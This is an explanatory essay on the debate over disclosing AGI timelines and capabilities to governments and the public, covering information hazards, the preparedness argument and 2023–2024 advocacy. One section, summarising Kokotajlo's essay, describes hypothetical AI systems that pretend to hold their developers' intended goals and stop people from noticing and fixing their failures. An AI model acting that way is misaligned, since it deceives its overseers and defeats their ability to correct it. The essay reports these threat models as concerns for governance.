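# The democratic case for telling governments and the public that AGI may be near

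## What does it mean to say that AGI may be near, and why did some people keep quiet about it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work, from writing software to drafting contracts to running a research programme. Researchers have disagreed for decades about when, or whether, anyone will build it. During the 2010s, some people in and around the AI field came to think it might be only years away. Some of them avoided saying so in public because they feared speeding up a race to build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Others have since argued that this silence was a mistake, because governments need time to prepare and citizens should have a say in such a big decision.

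### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI research is intellectual work. A company with AGI could use thousands of copies of it to build a better successor, the successor could do the same, and so on. People in the field call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion, and they disagree a good deal about how fast it would run and how long it would last.

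Writers define AGI and related milestones differently. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosopher's catalogue of the ways knowledge can do harm, uses the term AGI for machines whose general powers of reasoning exceed those of human beings, which is closer to superintelligence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts more specific milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" need only excel in one field, and arrives roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI. People who seem to disagree about dates may therefore be predicting different kinds of AI.

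A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Ideally it takes the form of a probability distribution, a spread of chances over the coming years. Someone with short timelines expects AGI probably within about ten years, often much sooner. (The label is relative, and some forecasters dislike it. Calling ten years "short" quietly treats some longer figure as the normal one, and they would rather everyone just gave numbers.)

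A hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving next year, then 5%, 9%, 8% and 6% in the four years after that, 5% in each of the next four, and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. That makes a 30% chance within five years. The total reaches 50% at the end of year nine, which is the median, so this forecaster only just has short timelines. The most likely single year is year three, at 9%. "AGI in five years" is a bad summary of this forecast, because the forecaster sees a 70% chance that five years will pass without AGI.

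Now suppose the five years pass without AGI. Someone who had predicted AGI within five years with 95% confidence gave that outcome a 5% chance, the forecaster in the example gave it 70%, and a sceptic who had put the chance of AGI at 5% gave it 95%. The outcome therefore favours the sceptic over the confident predictor by 19 to 1, but over the 30% forecaster by only about 1.4 to 1, which is very weak evidence. So it's unfair to call the 30% forecaster wrong, but it's also hard for an outsider to tell whether that forecaster is any good.

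Readers easily miss the distinction, even when the writers know it well. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI. Seven months later, they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The invented forecast above has the same kind of gap, between its most likely year, year three, and its median, year nine.

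### Information hazards and attention hazards

Much of the vocabulary for worrying about such statements comes from Bostrom, who defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is an obvious example, but a general idea can be hazardous even without such detail. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a capable physicist needs, and just showing that a bomb is possible makes it more likely that somebody else will try to build one.

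An attention hazard is an information hazard in which drawing attention to a possibility leads others to pursue it, even if the facts are already published. Bostrom explains that someone who wants to do harm faces an enormous number of possible methods and doesn't know which ones are worth the effort. If a country's experts constantly talk about defending against viral attack, an adversary learns that viruses are more promising than, say, conventional explosives. Repeating something can therefore do harm even if everyone already knows it, because repetition can make it more salient.

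News that AGI may be near can cause harm even if nobody who hears it is malicious. A company that hears AGI may be five years off, and starts its own project, may have excellent intentions. Bostrom also has a category for the harm that comes from a competitor learning something useful without wishing anyone ill.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard doesn't fit perfectly, because it covers only true information and a forecast about AGI is not yet true or false. If AGI turns out to be many decades away, the harm from a race that began with talk of short timelines would, strictly, have come from a mistaken forecast. But competitors act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. For example, Soviet officials thought the stated economics of the American Space Shuttle made no sense, inferred that it must have some secret use, and built a similar shuttle.

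Bostrom does not recommend secrecy as a general policy. The paper lists ways information can do harm but does not weigh them against the benefits. In many cases, Bostrom writes, the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because the dangers of ignorance are often greater. Clumsy suppression can also backfire, since a rival who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable. And restrictions on information have often served the interests of those who imposed them. Calling a forecast an attention hazard therefore identifies a possible harm from publishing it, but leaves open how large that harm is and what benefits publication would bring.

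### The reasoning behind the silence

The people who kept quiet reasoned, roughly, that a credible announcement that AGI may be only years away would bring it sooner. Most of the audience would not have taken the possibility seriously before, and would now conclude that something enormously valuable was within reach. Investors would put in money, companies would start or enlarge projects, and a government might decide that it must not come second.

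An earlier arrival leaves less time for alignment, the research into getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Suppose AGI would take twelve years if nobody made a fuss, and alignment needs ten. If the fuss removes three years, a margin of two years becomes a shortfall of one. More alignment researchers might make up some of the difference, but perhaps not much of it, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. Meanwhile each developer now has rivals close behind, and so has a reason to skimp on testing and other precautions that would delay a release. (How strong that reason is depends on the details of the race, which formal models try to pin down.)

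Bostrom gives a military example of why the leader in such a race might not hold its pace. A country far ahead of its enemies invests heavily to extend its lead, but it may be unable to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. If it can't, each new generation leaks, the lead stays the same, and both sides get weapons that make war more destructive sooner than they otherwise would. The country would have done better to develop weapons as slowly as it safely could.

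This reasoning assumes that people will hear "powerful" more clearly than "dangerous". If they heard both, publicity might bring regulation and caution as well as money, and the net effect could be reversed.

Besides fear of a race, concern for their reputations probably kept some people quiet. Bostrom points out that serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts crackpots, because working on it makes them look flaky. Forecasts of imminent AGI carried that stigma for years. Outsiders can't tell whether a researcher is staying silent to protect the world or a career.

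Recollections and forum comments show that a norm of keeping quiet about timelines existed in some influential places, but not how widespread it was. The clearest account is of a private talk in 2018, hosted by people whom Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI. According to someone who recalls the event, the hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They assumed, much as described above, that openness would persuade other actors that AI was important to get involved in, but not that the risk was high. Another researcher has described how others discouraged a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, because they thought a real conversation about the subject, even within one small intellectual community, would make AI come sooner. Around 2019, a third member of these circles reported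 that well-informed people often explicitly advised against sharing information about timelines. Not everyone followed the norm, and as early as 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, publicly gave even odds of AGI by 2028.

Some people in the same circles objected to the secrecy at the time. They said their colleagues were rearranging careers and savings around a belief whose grounds they could not inspect, each trusting that somebody better informed had checked. A harsher critic observed that a forecast of imminent AGI with secret reasons behind it is good for fundraising and impossible to disprove. People also disagreed about how much public discussion affected AI development. In a 2021 discussion, one defender of caution thought that talk of short timelines had encouraged some research on scaling (the gains that come from making models larger and training them on more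 data) and so contributed to OpenAI's decision to scale up hard. Even so, this person guessed that the benefits of public discussion outweighed the harms. The reply was that one more blog post was unlikely to sway anyone who had seen GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and still didn't believe in scaling, but that a famous researcher or politician might do so by announcing in a newspaper that a focused project could build AGI today.

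### Keeping a method secret and keeping a forecast secret

Much of this argument conflated two kinds of statement. "AGI is likely within ten years" is a forecast. "AGI is likely within ten years because this obscure technique, combined with that one, removes the main obstacle" is a forecast plus a research proposal. In Bostrom's terms, the proposal is an idea hazard, while the forecast alone is at most an attention hazard. The proposal is most dangerous when few people have heard of the technique, or when most of the field has but doesn't yet believe in it.

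Even for proposals, the effect of publishing is hard to judge. In about 2014, one researcher thought that a song plotted by frequency is basically an image, so off-the-shelf tools for altering images ought to work on music. The first paper the researcher knew of along those lines appeared in 2018. A post in 2014 might have brought that work forward, but the idea may have been less useful than it sounded, or nobody might have acted on it.

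It takes some effort to publish a forecast without revealing the method, because people naturally ask for the reasons behind a surprising forecast. Sceptics have a similar problem. They can best argue that AGI is far off by listing the abilities that current systems lack, but a clear enough list also serves as a set of research goals. One suggested compromise, which makes a forecast less persuasive but keeps it honest, was to publish the probabilities, say roughly how much of the estimate rests on technical views the forecaster won't disclose, and explain the rest, such as the reasoning from how long comparable technologies took.

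A legislator deciding whether a government should plan for AGI needs to know how likely it is and have some reason to trust the forecaster, but hardly ever needs to know how to build it. The compromise therefore withholds little that legislators need, and a person can consistently favour openness about dates and secrecy about methods.

By late 2026 forecasters were openly giving dates for AGI, many of them close. Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Ege Erdil,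 a researcher at Google DeepMind, is among the dissenters. He told Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that an intelligence explosion within three years was perhaps 10–20% likely, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

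## What exactly is the argument for telling people?

Call the case for speaking up the preparedness argument. Written out in full, it has six premises.

1. AI companies and their investors already act on the expectation that AGI is near.
2. Competitors will learn of important progress towards AGI whether or not anyone announces it.
3. Most officials and citizens won't, unless somebody tells them.
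4. If they find out early enough, they can use the time to prepare.
5. People have a claim to take part in decisions that could transform their lives.
6. Telling them would add little race acceleration, which means faster or less careful AI development by competitors or governments who learn that AGI may be near.

If all six hold, people with good grounds for expecting AGI soon should say so. (The list takes for granted that the chance of AGI within a few years is large enough to deserve a government's attention.)

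### Preparation and legitimacy

Two arguments share these premises. The first is about preparation and depends on lead time, the period between people taking a warning seriously and the event itself. The second is about legitimacy. A decision is legitimate when the people who must live with it have good reason to accept it, which depends partly on who made it, how they made it, and who could contest it. Both arguments assume that officials and citizens are currently uninformed.

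A warning can lead to preparation or give citizens a say without doing both. Suppose a government hears a public warning and sets up a committee whose report nobody reads. The warning led to no preparation, but citizens still had a chance to object. Now suppose a competent ministry is warned in confidence, prepares very well and tells nobody. Someone who cares only about preparation would have little more to ask for, even though citizens had no say.

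Race acceleration counts against both arguments, though it doesn't affect everyone equally. Suppose AGI is sixty months away, and without a warning officials will take it seriously only at month fifty, when the signs become hard to miss. Now suppose someone warns them today, they are persuaded after a year, and the publicity brings AGI forward by six months. The officials' lead time rises from ten months to forty-two. For alignment researchers, who already knew, it falls from sixty months to fifty-four. Whether that's a good trade depends on whether officials can do more with thirty-two extra months than researchers could have done with the six they lost.

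The premises about companies and competitors mostly serve to show that the acceleration would be small. People who are already working as fast as they can won't speed up on hearing that there is a race. Some of the expectations are also already public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has announced goals of an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Rivals who have seen these goals would learn little from another forecast with similar dates.

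But a company that firmly believes in AGI by 2030 and acts on that belief may still be slowed by a shortage of money, chips or electricity, and publicity could help with all of those. So the premises about companies and competitors make it more plausible that publicity would speed up development only a little, but they don't establish it.

How plausible they are also depends on the year. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots* (2023) reports that its author had been slightly against talking to governments about AGI, for fear they would invest in it and shorten timelines. The author completely changed position after OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a race. So a person could consistently have kept quiet in 2018 and spoken up in 2023.

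### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of *AI 2027*, gave the fullest statement of the argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines AGI as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, a stricter standard than usual, and he thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train one before 2030.

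Kokotajlo guesses that three to nine months typically pass between a leading company's AI first having some new capability and the public hearing about it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep quiet for longer, while they use the system to automate their own research and build more powerful successors. They would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder to catch up, and somebody shutting them down. Secrecy would also be easier than for earlier controversial technology projects, because fewer people need to know about it when AI does most of the research.

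A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials close to the president would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo gives examples of the questions they would have to settle. Is the system only pretending to have the goals its developers intended? Should they retrain it so that they can monitor its thinking, even if that costs a lot of money and makes it weaker? If the company and the government disagree, whom should it obey?

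Kokotajlo compares AGI development with rocketry. SpaceX's engineers have well-understood physics and decades of data, and their Starship test flights still blew up. They then worked out what was wrong and tried again. AGI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will end up with. Some failures would also lead the AI to stop people from noticing and fixing them, so developers may not get a second attempt. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result of secret development is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is fine.

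If alignment goes well instead, the same few people control a system that could help them take over the US government. Kokotajlo also worries that leaders who made reckless decisions along the way might fear a trial if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid one. He doesn't expect the White House to check the project much, because he expects its leaders to bring the president in early. A president who first hears about the project from a whistleblower may shut it down, but one who already knows about it will probably see the whistleblower as a traitor.

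Kokotajlo used to share the fear that openness would feed a race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI to seize power. He changed his mind mainly because he came to think the race was happening anyway, with rivals going pretty much as hard as they could. He also expects the Chinese government to find out whatever the American public knows, much as the Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project while Congress did not. And he lost faith in trying to make sure good people reach AGI first, because he now thinks events will be chaotic enough to tempt even good people to abuse their power.

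The argument depends heavily on the claim that rivals are already going as hard as they can, which Kokotajlo offers as a judgement rather than a finding. In a comment on the essay, one reader doubted that American companies spy on each other as well as the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project, and thought the disclosures Kokotajlo wants would point other companies at the right research and help them raise very large sums. The reply was that people in the industry and their investors largely know what is going on already, whereas the wider public can dismiss it as hype until a more credible source confirms it. If so, outsiders would learn much more from disclosure than rivals would, as the preparedness argument requires, but neither side had measured how much disclosure would speed rivals up.

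Kokotajlo also decided that his view of openness had been too crude. At one extreme, a company publishes its code and its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI system and let anyone with enough hardware run it. At the other, a tiny group keeps everything to itself. He now wants something in between, where the public knows what the latest systems can do and can criticise the people making the decisions, outside scientists can study the models, and terrorists can't get the weights.

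In practice, a company whose AI reached certain benchmark scores would start publishing how capable its internal systems were. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it was using internally. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes the system won't endanger the public. Employees could criticise the safety case online without having their comments vetted. Kokotajlo thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower onto the safety cases and related research, though he is less confident in any particular policy than in his diagnosis.

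He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions. The public would get information and a chance to criticise, but no vote. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, is much more pessimistic. Ruthenis argues that if the developers faithfully inform the president, the president ends up with the power. Ruthenis also argues that if they go public and try to set up a democratic process for choosing the AI's goals, either the government will take over the process or the result will be close to random, because nobody knows how to reliably combine so many people's preferences. This is a serious objection to the hope that disclosure will lead to a truly democratic decision, but a weaker one to the more modest hope that a small group will find it harder to seize power if everyone else knows what it is doing.

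### Models that nobody outside has tried

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a further reason to worry about hidden systems. A model often gives better answers if it computes for longer on each question. Ord describes how a company could use this in training by letting a model work at length on many problems, training a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and then repeating the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, and within 72 hours it could beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to nil. Ord thinks it's unclear whether the method would work for general-purpose AI. If it does, a company's best model could go through many rounds of improvement before anyone outside the company had used it.

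Ord argues that when a company keeps a model to itself, policymakers and the public can't try it, so the range of policies that people regard as acceptable won't shift in response. Governments will then regulate less than they otherwise would, and the model's eventual release will be a more abrupt shock. Outsiders also won't know whether timelines are shortening, so they will find it hard to tell whether the situation calls for emergency measures. Ord concludes that it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for greater ones.

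Forecasts alone may not convince people that AGI is near. A legislator might hear in January that AGI is probably three years away, try a public chatbot in February, find it useful but unremarkable, and conclude that forecasters exaggerate. If the chatbot's developer is running a much better model internally, the legislator has reasoned sensibly from evidence that is months out of date.

According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal models, companies sometimes use a model in-house for a long time before releasing it, and may have strong incentives never to release their most advanced ones. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model generates none of the user reports and press coverage that a released product does. Two state laws from 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to submit confidential summaries of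 the risks from internal use. But neither law requires developers to submit the underlying test data or sets up an independent way to check the summaries.

Companies do sometimes announce a capability early. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, and described a big jump in its hacking abilities, before releasing the model. That counts against the idea that companies will always stay quiet by default. But it offers little reassurance about cases where a company would rather not announce, and outsiders have no good way to count those.

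### What to disclose, and to whom

"Telling people" can mean disclosing a forecast, a company's unreleased capabilities, or one's view of what should be done. Anyone can offer a forecast, such as "AGI is more likely than not by 2031", but hardly anyone outside a company could report that its newest model does a month of an engineer's work unaided. A rival would also learn more from that report. "Nobody should train AGI in secret" is an opinion about policy and reveals no technical information. Kokotajlo wants chief executives to state that opinion publicly and promise to abide by it, even if they doubt that anyone could train AGI in secret.

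The people who kept quiet in the 2010s were mostly withholding forecasts, whereas Kokotajlo's essay is mostly about capabilities. Someone could agree with the essay and still think that publishing forecasts does more harm than good, or could support publishing forecasts but think a company has no duty to disclose its test results.

Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, disagreed about a vetoed California AI bill, but they wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) together. They proposed that a company should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, but needn't reveal the method behind it. A government institute could even pass on the news without naming the company. Their reasons were largely democratic. The leading companies had all said that AI policy should come from democratic deliberation, and Ball and Kokotajlo answered that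 people can't deliberate if they have "no idea what is being built".

It's harder to separate a capability from the evidence for it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to keep this evidence from competitors. But if it is even partly right, the premise that disclosure does little to accelerate the race is more likely to hold for conclusions than for the evidence behind them, and readers have to take more on trust. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), written by someone who had just run a public assessment of risk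 at AI companies, complains that evaluators like METR must justify in advance everything they want to publish.

Confidential access still let METR question one of Anthropic's judgments. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement on 5 November, nearly four months after mid-July.

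The choice of audience involves a similar trade-off. Officials briefed in confidence can receive sensitive details and act on them quickly, but a secret briefing for a handful of people around the president is close to the arrangement Kokotajlo fears. A legislature can pass laws, approve spending and summon witnesses, and voters can vote its members out. But it does much of its work in public, so a company can't expect it to keep secrets for long. Telling the public informs everyone, including competitors.

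Charnock and colleagues suggest giving different audiences different amounts of detail. For example, a company's rivals might speed up their own automated research if they learned that it had moved much of its computing power to internal use, so the company could publish a rough summary and give regulators the detailed figures. It could also briefly delay some public disclosures. These measures would help officials prepare at fairly low risk. But citizens could contest only what the summary revealed, and would have to trust officials to understand the rest.

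### The trouble with telling governments

Defenders of the preparedness argument say both that a warning adds little race acceleration, because everyone who matters is already racing, and that it is useful, because governments don't know AGI may be near. But governments matter a great deal, because they have tax revenue, spies and the power to override planning rules, which no company has. A government that hasn't realised AGI may be near isn't yet racing to build it, so warning it could create a powerful new competitor. If governments already know, a warning won't create that competitor, but it won't give them any lead time either.

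Telling governments about AGI may encourage less racing if some officials already know and others don't. A commenter on *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025) thought "the government" was too large and diffuse to know much as a whole beyond a few headlines, and that some teams understood the subject while others had no idea where to begin. If the security agencies are already pursuing advanced AI and the employment ministry has never considered it, telling the ministry would help it prepare and hardly add to the racing. This works less well if the security agencies have only half noticed, because the news could reach them from the ministry.

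Governments that care about ordinary AI for economic or military reasons may already do most of what a government racing to AGI would do, in which case telling them about AGI would speed them up little. But a country can subsidise chip factories for years and still be far from a Manhattan Project for AI.

A government can also restrain a race to AGI, because it can slow every developer on its territory and negotiate with other governments. A single company that slows down just falls behind. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) describes how this might begin, with a couple of officials visiting each leading company and asking unofficially to follow its progress. It argues that existing American laws, such as those on exporting military technology, would let the government go much further once it took AGI seriously. The United States and China might even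 cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Having fewer AGI projects would make it less likely that somebody reckless or malicious runs one.

The same author warns that government control could put AGI in dangerous hands and make the race more hostile, since the competitors would be countries with a history of distrust. The author doesn't know whether government control would be a good thing, which leaves the premise about race acceleration unproved.

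That premise should be about the net effect of a warning. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a warning makes a government race, bringing AGI two years closer, a 30% chance that it makes the government restrain developers, delaying AGI by three years, and a 40% chance that it does nothing. On average, AGI then arrives about four months later. If the chances of racing and restraint are instead 40% and 20%, it arrives more than two months sooner. Nobody knows the real numbers well enough to be confident even about whether a warning would speed up or delay AGI. Whatever the average, a warning is also a big gamble, because a world with a government-led race is very different from one with government restraint.

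Officials may be more likely to choose restraint if they hear about AGI's danger as well as its power, and in particular that a misaligned AGI could turn on the country that built it. But the power is much easier to explain, and people in national security already focus on staying ahead of other countries. So it is risky to give them a forecast that doesn't explain the danger or what to do about it.

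The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, has since proposed an even more radical kind of openness, combined with limits on AI development. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026) recommends publishing nearly all frontier AI research, including the algorithms, while keeping model weights secure. The group very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this plan, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites that they couldn't leave. It accepts the leakage because it thinks poor regulation is a bigger danger than secret projects, and because the plan includes a deal between the United States and China to limit the pace of AI development, with compliance that each side can verify. Companies would also have less reason to hurry, since their competitors could immediately use any new algorithm. Without the deal, the same openness would give most of the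 leader's methods to rivals who were still free to race.

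## Who made this argument between 2023 and 2025, and to what end?

People publicly made parts of the preparedness argument at least two years before Kokotajlo's essay against secret AGI projects. The first of them mostly addressed colleagues in AI safety. By 2025 the audience included newspaper readers, podcast listeners and the US Senate, and the speakers no longer agreed on what they wanted it to do.

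### 2023: warnings from inside the field

In February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release, staff at Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, wrote on a forum that they saw a significant probability of AGI in less than five years. They could not think of any remaining obstacle that would take more than six months of serious effort to overcome. They wrote the post because people were consistently surprised to hear these views from them.

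They discussed dates openly but were guarded about methods. They invited readers who thought major obstacles remained to say so in the comments, but asked them not to name the obstacles, presumably to avoid suggesting research goals. This made the post less persuasive. One commenter thought there were good arguments for short timelines, but that the post had skipped them and told people to panic and gossip instead.

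The authors asked readers only to question people at AI companies about whether humanity should be racing to AGI and what their plan for alignment was, and then to share the answers. They also listed arguments they had heard against slowing down. One was that policymakers are clueless about AI and would fail if they intervened, so engineers should keep deciding where the technology goes. Someone who accepts the preparedness argument would agree that policymakers are clueless about AI but conclude that someone should inform them.

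Two months later, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (Hogarth, 2023) brought the argument to a much larger audience, the readers of the *Financial Times*. Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and owned a small stake in Anthropic, described a dinner in London that February. He asked another guest, a researcher who had made important contributions to the industry, how far away AGI was. The guest replied that it was possible "from now onwards". Hogarth asked the researcher whether he shouldn't then be warning people. The researcher was clearly grappling with the question, but seemed to Hogarth to be carried along by the pace of the work.

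Hogarth was angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight, which he thought deeply wrong. This is the legitimacy argument, and it doesn't require a precise date for AGI. Hogarth admitted that other estimates of its arrival ranged from a decade to half a century or more.

Hogarth mostly disclosed how the companies were spending their effort. In 2021, fewer than 100 people worked on alignment across the leading laboratories. They made up about 2% of DeepMind's staff, 7% of OpenAI's and 42% of Anthropic's. He also reported that many people working at the frontier privately admitted they had no way to slow down and coordinate, an admission that is arguably more useful to a legislator than another forecast. He believed they would sincerely welcome governments stepping in.

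Hogarth wanted governments to hold hearings where AI leaders would be questioned under oath about their timelines and cross-examined by independent experts. He also wanted governments to regulate access to the most advanced chips before the end of 2023. In the longer run, he imagined a single secure facility, modeled on the European physics laboratory CERN, as the only place where anyone could legally try to build what he called "God-like AI", by which he meant superintelligence. A reader on a forum that reposted the essay complained that the phrase gave critics an easy target. Hogarth said he would no longer invest in companies that contributed to the race. He doubted that his warning would be enough, and thought it would probably take a catastrophe to wake up the public and governments.

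By October some of the anger was directed at the AI safety community itself. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour were less concerned with people hiding their timelines than with people hiding their opinions about policy. The two kept meeting people who thought AGI development should stop, considered that infeasible, and so publicly supported something milder without mentioning what they really thought. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because in their view hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is a lie even if every sentence is true.

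Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises specific safeguards as its models become more capable. Many safety researchers endorsed these policies much more loudly than they voiced their belief that a saner world would stop. So when Leahy and Alfour called for a stop, people told them they were a minority even among experts. Both thought everyone who kept quiet made it harder for the next person to speak.

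Suppose, for example, that a hundred experts favour a halt, but each will only say so once ten others have. Nobody speaks, and a legislator who counts public statements concludes that no expert favours a halt. If ten of them speak anyway, the other ninety follow. The legislator then counts a hundred experts in favour, although none of them has changed their mind.

The first commenter on the essay objected that this isn't what people usually mean by lying, and that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they don't misstate their preference elsewhere. Someone can also consistently think that an ideal society would pause and that scaling policies are the best option in this one.

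The objection answers the accusation of lying, but the two cases differ in what the listener can guess. Everyone knows that someone campaigning for a $15 minimum wage might want a higher one. A legislator who hears an expert praise a company's safety policy probably won't guess that the expert thinks continuing carries more than a 10% chance of killing everybody, as Leahy and Alfour did. An expert can reasonably campaign for a weaker policy without mentioning the one they prefer. Keeping quiet about the size of the risk is harder to defend, because the legislator needs that estimate to judge any policy.

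### June 2024: the right to warn

In the summer of 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published the same month, contained no forecast. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

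The signatories said that AI companies held substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how serious the risks were. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. Employees could have filled the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks involved no illegal conduct.

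The signatories demanded that companies not punish or silence people for criticising them over risk, and that they give those people an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent body. If no adequate channel existed, the signatories wanted employees to be free to go public, as long as they avoided releasing confidential details unnecessarily. They also accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. Conjecture's staff had made roughly the same distinction between warning people about a dangerous technology and telling them how to build it.

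William Saunders, who signed the letter, later told senators that OpenAI gave departing employees a non-disparagement agreement. Employees lost all their equity if they refused to sign, and those who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. These terms might have kept an employee silent even if they were completely convinced by the preparedness argument.

### The Senate hearing of 17 September 2024

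Saunders was speaking at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The office of its chair, Richard Blumenthal, announced it in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024) as the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress. Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had already drafted a framework for licensing AI developers. Unlike at the earlier hearings, all four witnesses had been insiders at AI companies and had left or fallen out with them.

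Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University and had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she focused on AGI, which she defined as AI roughly as smart as a human, because it was the topic on which she saw the widest gap between discussions inside the leading companies and those in policy circles. She wrote that outsiders often treated AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while the companies' scientists and engineers treated it as an entirely serious goal. Many of them thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take as little as one to three.

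Toner was reporting other people's beliefs, and she told the senators she didn't know how long they had to prepare. Her evidence is narrower than a forecast but more solid, because a board member is well placed to learn what a company's researchers expect, even if she can't easily tell whether they are right. She concluded that even if the shortest estimates were wrong, human-level AI within a decade or two was a real possibility that called for significant preparation straight away.

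Toner also tried to stop the senators from getting stuck on definitions. She thought policymakers could leave the debate over what counts as AGI to the experts. It mattered more to her that companies were putting billions of dollars and thousands of very talented people into building machines that could do more and more human tasks, and that they seemed to be succeeding. This is sensible up to a point, since a finance ministry can prepare for a recession without settling exactly how to define one.

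Toner wanted Congress to lay the groundwork for stronger oversight that could come into force as AI advanced. Lawmakers would need a way to tell how far AI has advanced in order to specify which systems a law covers or when stricter rules begin. But Toner testified that there was no agreed scientific method for measuring progress towards AGI or comparing the capabilities of different models. She therefore asked for money to develop such methods. She also asked for transparency requirements, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government and clearer rules about who is liable when AI causes harm.

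Toner anticipated the objection that regulation would let China take the lead. She had studied the Chinese AI industry and thought it was far from overtaking the American one, partly because of China's own AI regulations and weak economy. She therefore gave the senators a reason not to respond to her warning by racing, a reason few others who warned about AGI in these years offered.

Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), Toner answered that it depended entirely on how fast the company's research progressed. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were correct, and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong. A senator who knew all about OpenAI's safety procedures but not its timelines couldn't have judged whether the procedures were adequate.

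William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI, where he worked on alignment, and resigned in February 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and thought it plausible that someone could build such a system in as little as three years. As evidence, he cited an international computing competition that he had trained for years to enter as a teenager. OpenAI's previous system would have failed to qualify, but the one it announced a few days before the hearing could win a gold medal, a better result than his own.

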